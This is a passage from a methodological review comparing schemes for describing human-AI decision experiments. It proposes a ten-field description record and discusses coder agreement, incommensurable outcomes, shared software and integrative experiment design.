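- **Decide:** combine the help received with the other information and fix the outcome.
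- **Provide:** offer a solution to a secondary task.
- **Display:** show supporting information, such as an explanation or a confidence level.
- **Request:** ask the other party for an answer or for information.
- **Collect:** gather information about the task and pass it on.
- **Modify:** change what the other party produced.
- **Delegate:** keep the decision or transfer it.

If a radiologist reads a film, sees the AI's estimate with a highlighted region and then writes the report, the sequence is *person predicts, AI predicts, AI displays, person decides*. Without the first step, the sequence describes an experiment in which the AI's answer comes first.

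The researchers grouped the sequences in 105 articles published between 2013 and June 2023 into seven patterns:

| Pattern | What happens | Sequences, out of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The AI's answer appears together with the case | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The person answers, then sees the AI's answer | 28 |
| Request-driven assistance | The person has to ask for an answer or information | 25 |
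| Secondary assistance | The AI gives related information, such as a risk score, but no answer | 16 |
| User-guided adjustments | The person changes the AI's inputs or corrects its output | 9 |
| Delegation | One party can hand the decision to the other | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information over several exchanges, then answers | 6 |

The counts add up to 160 because a sequence can contain more than one pattern. In 14 sequences, people asked for the AI's answer, but asking was optional in only three, so most of these experiments could not show whether people would choose to use the AI.

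The mix of patterns also varies by field. In healthcare, Gomez and colleagues found 14 sequences with the AI's answer first and one with delegation. In finance and business, they found six with the AI's answer first and three with delegation. If a reviewer finds that AI helps investors more than doctors, part of the difference may come from the designs that researchers in each field prefer.

The small number of dialogues is weak evidence about current research, because the search ended about seven months after ChatGPT's release and covered only decision tasks. The restriction to decision tasks excludes most experiments on writing or inventing things with a chatbot.

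Unlike the levels of automation, the blocks record order precisely, but they are less helpful for escalation. The delegation pattern covers both people who pass photographs to an AI and AIs that pass photographs to people, although the main question in the first case is whether people can tell which cases to hand over, and in the second whether the AI can. The researchers describe the wildlife study as delegation by the AI that turns into AI-first assistance. That fits only two of its four conditions, because participants in the other two never saw the AI's prediction.

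### Pay, feedback and stakes

Two experiments with the same sequence of steps can still differ in ways that affect the results. *For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) classifies 55 experiments on reliance along 18 dimensions in four groups: the collaboration, the agents, the task and the conditions that the researchers set in advance.

In 40 of the 55 experiments on reliance that they counted, participants never learned whether their answers were right. Only 24 paid people according to their performance, and 44 used low-stakes tasks. The AI gave advice in 54 and carried out the task itself in 4. In 26, people saw the advice before forming their own judgement, and in 29 they saw it afterwards, a much more even split than in the broader sample of Gomez and colleagues.

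How much detail to include is partly a matter of taste. Schaschek and colleagues began with 35 dimensions, expanded them to 74 after reading 15 experiments closely, then merged them into 28 and finally 18. None of the final 18 covers what triggers a handoff, human-alone and AI-alone results, or how often the AI was right on the cases people saw.

### A scheme for clinical trials

The newest scheme, from Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), is for medicine. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* sorts trials by the AI's task, its relationship to people, the form of the interaction and who interacts with it. The four dimensions contain 29 categories, and a trial can belong to several.

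They define interaction broadly. A doctor who sees an AI's output and deliberately ignores it is interacting with it, because ignoring it is a response, but a doctor who never notices the output probably isn't. The distinction matters for measuring reliance, since someone who overlooks a warning and someone who reads and rejects it make the same final decision for different reasons.

The table compares how the schemes would label some common arrangements. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person decides each case, and "human-out-of-the-loop" means the AI acts without oversight.

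| What happens | Level of automation | Gomez and colleagues | Schaschek and colleagues | Woolley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's answer, then decides | 4 | AI-first assistance | Advisory AI, advice before judgement | AI first, human-in-the-loop |
| The person answers, sees the AI's answer and can revise | 4 | AI-follow assistance | Advisory AI, advice after judgement | AI follows, human-in-the-loop |
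| The person hands over the task and cannot veto the result | 7 to 10 | Delegation | Performative AI | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| The AI passes an uncertain case to a person | Varies by case | Delegation | No separate category | No separate category |
| The person and the AI exchange several messages | No separate level | AI-guided dialogue or user-guided adjustments | No separate category | Iterative interaction |

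The schemes agree fairly well about advice, which most of the experiments test. They are much weaker on escalation, even though companies that deploy AI agents have to decide when an agent should hand over a task.

### A short description record

Each scheme leaves out something a reader needs to compare two studies. A record with ten fields can cover most of the gaps. It combines the schemes with the comparisons from earlier sections, and no research group has tested or adopted it.

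Who has the right to make the final decision and the trigger come from work on levels of automation. Who moves first, what information is shown and whether using the AI is optional come from the building blocks. The task, its score and the consequences of errors have counterparts among the dimensions for reliance experiments, and the number of rounds has a counterpart in the clinical scheme. The remaining fields are the baselines and the AI's accuracy on the cases that people saw.

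The next table fills in the record for the pension experiment (Choi et al.), the wildlife experiment (Bondi et al.), the Alibaba experiment (Wang et al.) and the bargaining game (Zhu et al.). In the Alibaba column, "worker" means the person supervising the agent.

| Field | Pension | Wildlife | Alibaba | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and score | Divide a pension among 11 products; how far the choice follows the advice | Say whether a picture contains an animal; share correct | Solve a customer's problem; chat length, rating, repeat contacts | Trade chips; share of the possible group gain |
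| First mover | Person | AI | AI agent, on the chats it handles | AI (Advisor, Delegate) or person (Coach) |
| Trigger | None | AI's score falls between two thresholds | Algorithm detects a request beyond the agent or an upset customer, or worker steps in | Player's choice on each turn |
| Final decision right | Person | Person, on the pictures tested | Agent until a takeover, then worker | Player, or AI when the player uses the Delegate |
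| Information shown | Own portfolio beside the AI's; an explanation for half the people | Picture with one of four messages | Conversation so far and any alert | Suggested move, comments on a draft, or reasons for the AI's move |
| Rounds | One revision | One answer | Many messages, at most one takeover | Nine turns per game |
| Optional use | Advice always appears, but people can ignore it | No choice of whether to see the message | Worker can take over early | Yes, on every turn |
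| Baselines | Person's first portfolio; AI's portfolio | Same pictures without a message; AI alone | Workers without the agent; no agent without a supervisor | People without AI in an earlier study; AIs playing one another |
| Error costs | Bonus of 500 to 30,000 won depends on simulated returns | None; flat payment of £7 | Real customers; workers' pay depends partly on volume | Bonus depends on the value of the chips |
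| AI accuracy on tested cases | Undefined, because there is no single right portfolio | 50%, by design | No answer key; repeat contacts are a rough guide | No single right move; AIs alone scored 0.595 |

The last row shows why a general accuracy figure can mislead. The wildlife AI was correct on about 97% of the data that the researchers used to set its thresholds, and individual people were correct on about 96%. In the experiment, the AI was correct on half of the pictures, and people without a message were correct on 58%. A reader who knew only the first pair of figures would expect participants to do well by following the AI.

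### A comparison that works and one that doesn't

The pension experiment and the Coach games cover different subjects but have similar designs. In both, the person acts first, the AI responds, and the person can revise before making the final decision. Money depends on the result, and there is no single right answer. These similarities make it reasonable to compare how often people revised. In the pension experiment, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, while 31% of players changed a proposal after the Coach's comments.

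Some of the fields that differ may explain the gap. Pension participants may have revised more often because they saw a complete alternative that they could copy, whereas the Coach commented on the player's own draft. Optional use is a less plausible explanation, because players who chose to consult the Coach should have been more open to its comments than people who received advice automatically. Part of the gap may also come from the measure, since a portfolio has eleven numbers and a change to any of them counts as a revision. A researcher could test the first explanation by having the Coach offer a finished counterproposal to a random half of players.

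The bargaining players were under time pressure, which none of the record's ten fields covers. Researchers could note it in the rounds field.

The wildlife and Alibaba experiments look like a more natural pair, because an AI "defers" to a person in the first and an agent "escalates" to one in the second. Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Chats with emotional escalations were rated 0.928 points lower than similar chats handled by a worker from the start. Someone might conclude that handing over to people works for photographs but not for upset customers.

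The record rules this out because the two figures measure different effects. In the wildlife experiment, every picture had already been passed to a person, and the researchers varied only what that person was told, so their result measures the effect of a message. The Alibaba figure also reflects whatever had gone wrong in the chat before the trigger.

Alibaba could produce a comparable result by randomising what workers see when they take over. Some might read that the customer seems upset, while others see only the conversation.

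### Whether coders can fill it in

A record is useful only if different people would fill it in the same way. Gomez and colleagues split the articles between two authors, and one author then checked the results. This can catch mistakes, but it cannot measure how often two independent coders would choose the same label.

Woolley and colleagues had two human reviewers and six language models independently classify the registry entries for 15 clinical trials, answering "true", "false" or "uncertain" for each of the 29 categories. On average, 7.6 of the eight coders agreed about whether the AI was a tool. Agreement was lowest on whether a person oversaw the AI's actions (4.1 of eight) and whether the person judged the case before seeing the AI's output (4.9).

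These figures show less agreement than they appear to. The published totals are consistent with counting how many of the eight gave the most common answer. If each of the eight had picked one of the three answers at random, that count would average about 4.1, the same as the result for oversight. The categories with the least agreement are also close to the first mover and the final decision right, two of the most important fields in the record.

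But the test was unusually hard. The researchers deliberately included trials they expected to be hard to classify, and five of the six language models were small ones that run on a local computer. The coders also saw only the registry entries, without attached documents or published papers. The human reviewers answered "uncertain" more often than the models did, which may be the better answer when an entry leaves out the relevant facts.

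Some entries left out a lot, and no coding scheme can recover the missing facts. In one trial, a computer program tailored letters to parents who smoked, using a measure of nicotine exposure from their baby's nappies. The entry does not state whether a health professional read the letters before they went out. In another, patients recovering from joint replacement received a report on their walking and six personalised exercises. Nurses removed unsuitable exercises, but it is unclear whether the nurses or the AI had chosen the exercises.

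Medical journals already have reporting guidelines that cover some of this information. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials of AI, includes how users interact with the AI and what expertise they need. Compliance has been poor, and a 2022 review that Woolley and colleagues cite found that none of 41 trials of machine learning in healthcare met every item. Ten short fields might be easier to complete than a long checklist, particularly if the researchers who ran the experiment fill them in and can write "not measured".

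### Outcomes that don't share a scale

Even with complete records, some pairs of results would not be suitable for averaging. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, an analysis of how working with AI affects people afterwards, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) describe four studies in the same terms: what people did with the AI, what the comparison group did, what the researchers measured, and how long afterwards they measured it. They accept this limit and decline to calculate an average effect.

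| Study | What researchers measured after the AI was gone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 86 medical students, half of them trained with an AI that was always wrong about one kind of case | Errors on that kind of case | 26% after training with the AI, 1% without it |
| 289 medical students with different kinds of AI support | Accuracy on cases with a hidden diagnostic sign | 56% after feedback on each case, 48% after advice alone |
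| Nearly a thousand Turkish pupils practising maths | Exam score minutes later | Ordinary chatbot −5.4 points, tutor version −0.4 |
| 375 people with misconceptions about psychology | Strength of belief, from 0 to 100 | 37 points lower after a corrective AI dialogue than after a neutral one, 21 points lower two months later |

Researchers could convert all four results to standard deviations, but an average of a diagnostic error, an exam score and a belief would not correspond to anything a person experiences. Higher numbers are also better in the middle two rows and worse in the others.

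Even two results called "accuracy" may not be comparable. In the second study, the right answer to every hidden-sign case was "positive", so students who said "positive" more readily would score higher on those cases without being any better at spotting the sign. The other results fit this possibility. Students who had received feedback were right on 74% of cases with familiar signs, compared with 78% after advice alone, while overall accuracy was about the same, at 66% and 65%.

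The last study shows why a description has to include the baseline. The advantage of the corrective dialogue over the neutral one shrank by about 16 points in two months. Only 6 of those points came from people in the corrective group slipping back into their old beliefs. The other 10 came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconception weakened although their dialogue had not tried to correct it. They may have drifted towards a more typical answer, since the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception. More of the neutral group also dropped out (20%, against 12%), which makes the split less certain.

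Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the Turkish school, which cover only 44 randomised classes. With methods designed for small numbers of groups, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary chatbot's effect on exam scores runs from −12.4 to +1.5 points. The 17% fall that Bastani and colleagues reported could therefore be due to chance. The gains during practice remained, and there was still no detectable gain in the exam.

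Their approach suggests that the description record can help a reviewer decide which studies to average together and which to discuss side by side. The record could also include when researchers took the score, since an experiment that ended while people still had the AI would show none of these effects.

### Shared software

If two teams ran their experiments on the same software, they could take much of the description from the software. Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) note in *WebXAII* that researchers usually build an interface for a single study and rarely share it. Their open-source software, WebXAII, keeps the whole procedure in a configuration file, including the instructions, the order of the screens, the cases and the questionnaires. Another team can load the file, change one step and run the experiment again. Readers could also check the file to see whether people answered before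 or after seeing the AI's advice.

WebXAII displays AI outputs that researchers prepared beforehand. This suits advice experiments because researchers can give every participant exactly the same advice, but participants cannot converse with the AI. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for experiments that need conversation. Researchers connect participants to a live language model and set its instructions, tone and response length. The platform logs the conversation along with pauses, deletions and the time people spend composing each message.

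A live model makes the experiment more realistic but harder to repeat. Two participants in the same condition can get different replies, and a company may change or withdraw the model before another team tries to repeat the study. Researchers could reduce the problem by recording the exact model version and publishing the conversations.

Neither platform has yet shown that shared software makes findings easier to compare. WebXAII's developers rebuilt the procedure of a published study to show that the software could handle it, and the first study planned for HARP had not begun collecting data when HARP's developers described it. The files would also cover only part of the record, because they could specify what appears on the screen but not how an error would affect a hospital or how well its doctors perform without AI.

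### Sampling the space of designs

A description record helps readers compare experiments that researchers designed separately. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, argue that researchers should plan experiments to be comparable from the start. They call their approach *integrative experiment design*. It has four main steps:

1. List the ways in which experiments on a question could differ. Each becomes one dimension of a space, and each possible experiment is a point in it.
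2. Choose a sample of points from across the space and run those experiments.
3. Use the results to build a theory or statistical model that predicts what would happen at other points.
4. Test the predictions with new experiments, and choose later ones where the model is most uncertain.

One of their examples is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars. It varied many features of the dilemmas at once, such as the number and age of the people at risk, and collected millions of decisions.

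Researchers could use the fields of the record as dimensions to vary in experiments on people working with AI. Suppose they vary who answers first, whether the AI explains its answer, whether using it is optional, whether people get feedback and whether errors cost money. With two options for each and three levels of AI accuracy, there are 2⁵ × 3 = 96 possible designs. Testing all of them with 50 people each would take 4,800 participants. The researchers could instead run 60 of the designs with 3,000 people, fit a model to the results of 50 designs and check how well it predicts the other 10. If the model did no better than guessing the average result, they would know they did not yet understand which features matter.

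Pairing tasks and arrangements at random would fix a serious weakness of meta-analysis, which has to accept whatever mix researchers happened to choose. Random pairing makes the comparison fair. It could also reveal combinations that matter. For instance, feedback might help only when the AI explains itself, and Berger and colleagues found hints of this in their reanalysis.

This approach leaves out any feature that nobody thinks to include as a dimension, such as the clock in the bargaining game. The number of designs also grows quickly, from 96 with one task to 960 with ten. A sample can represent them all only if similar designs tend to give similar results, which may not be true. For example, a small change in the AI's accuracy could matter a great deal at the point where the AI becomes more accurate than the person.

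The cheapest experiments to run in large numbers are short online tasks, so a model built from them might predict the behaviour of online workers very well but that of radiologists badly. Researchers would still need separate studies in hospitals and companies to check its predictions, and some experimental designs are off limits in those settings. Researchers can show online volunteers an AI that is wrong half the time, but a hospital could not use one when patients' treatment depended on its answers.
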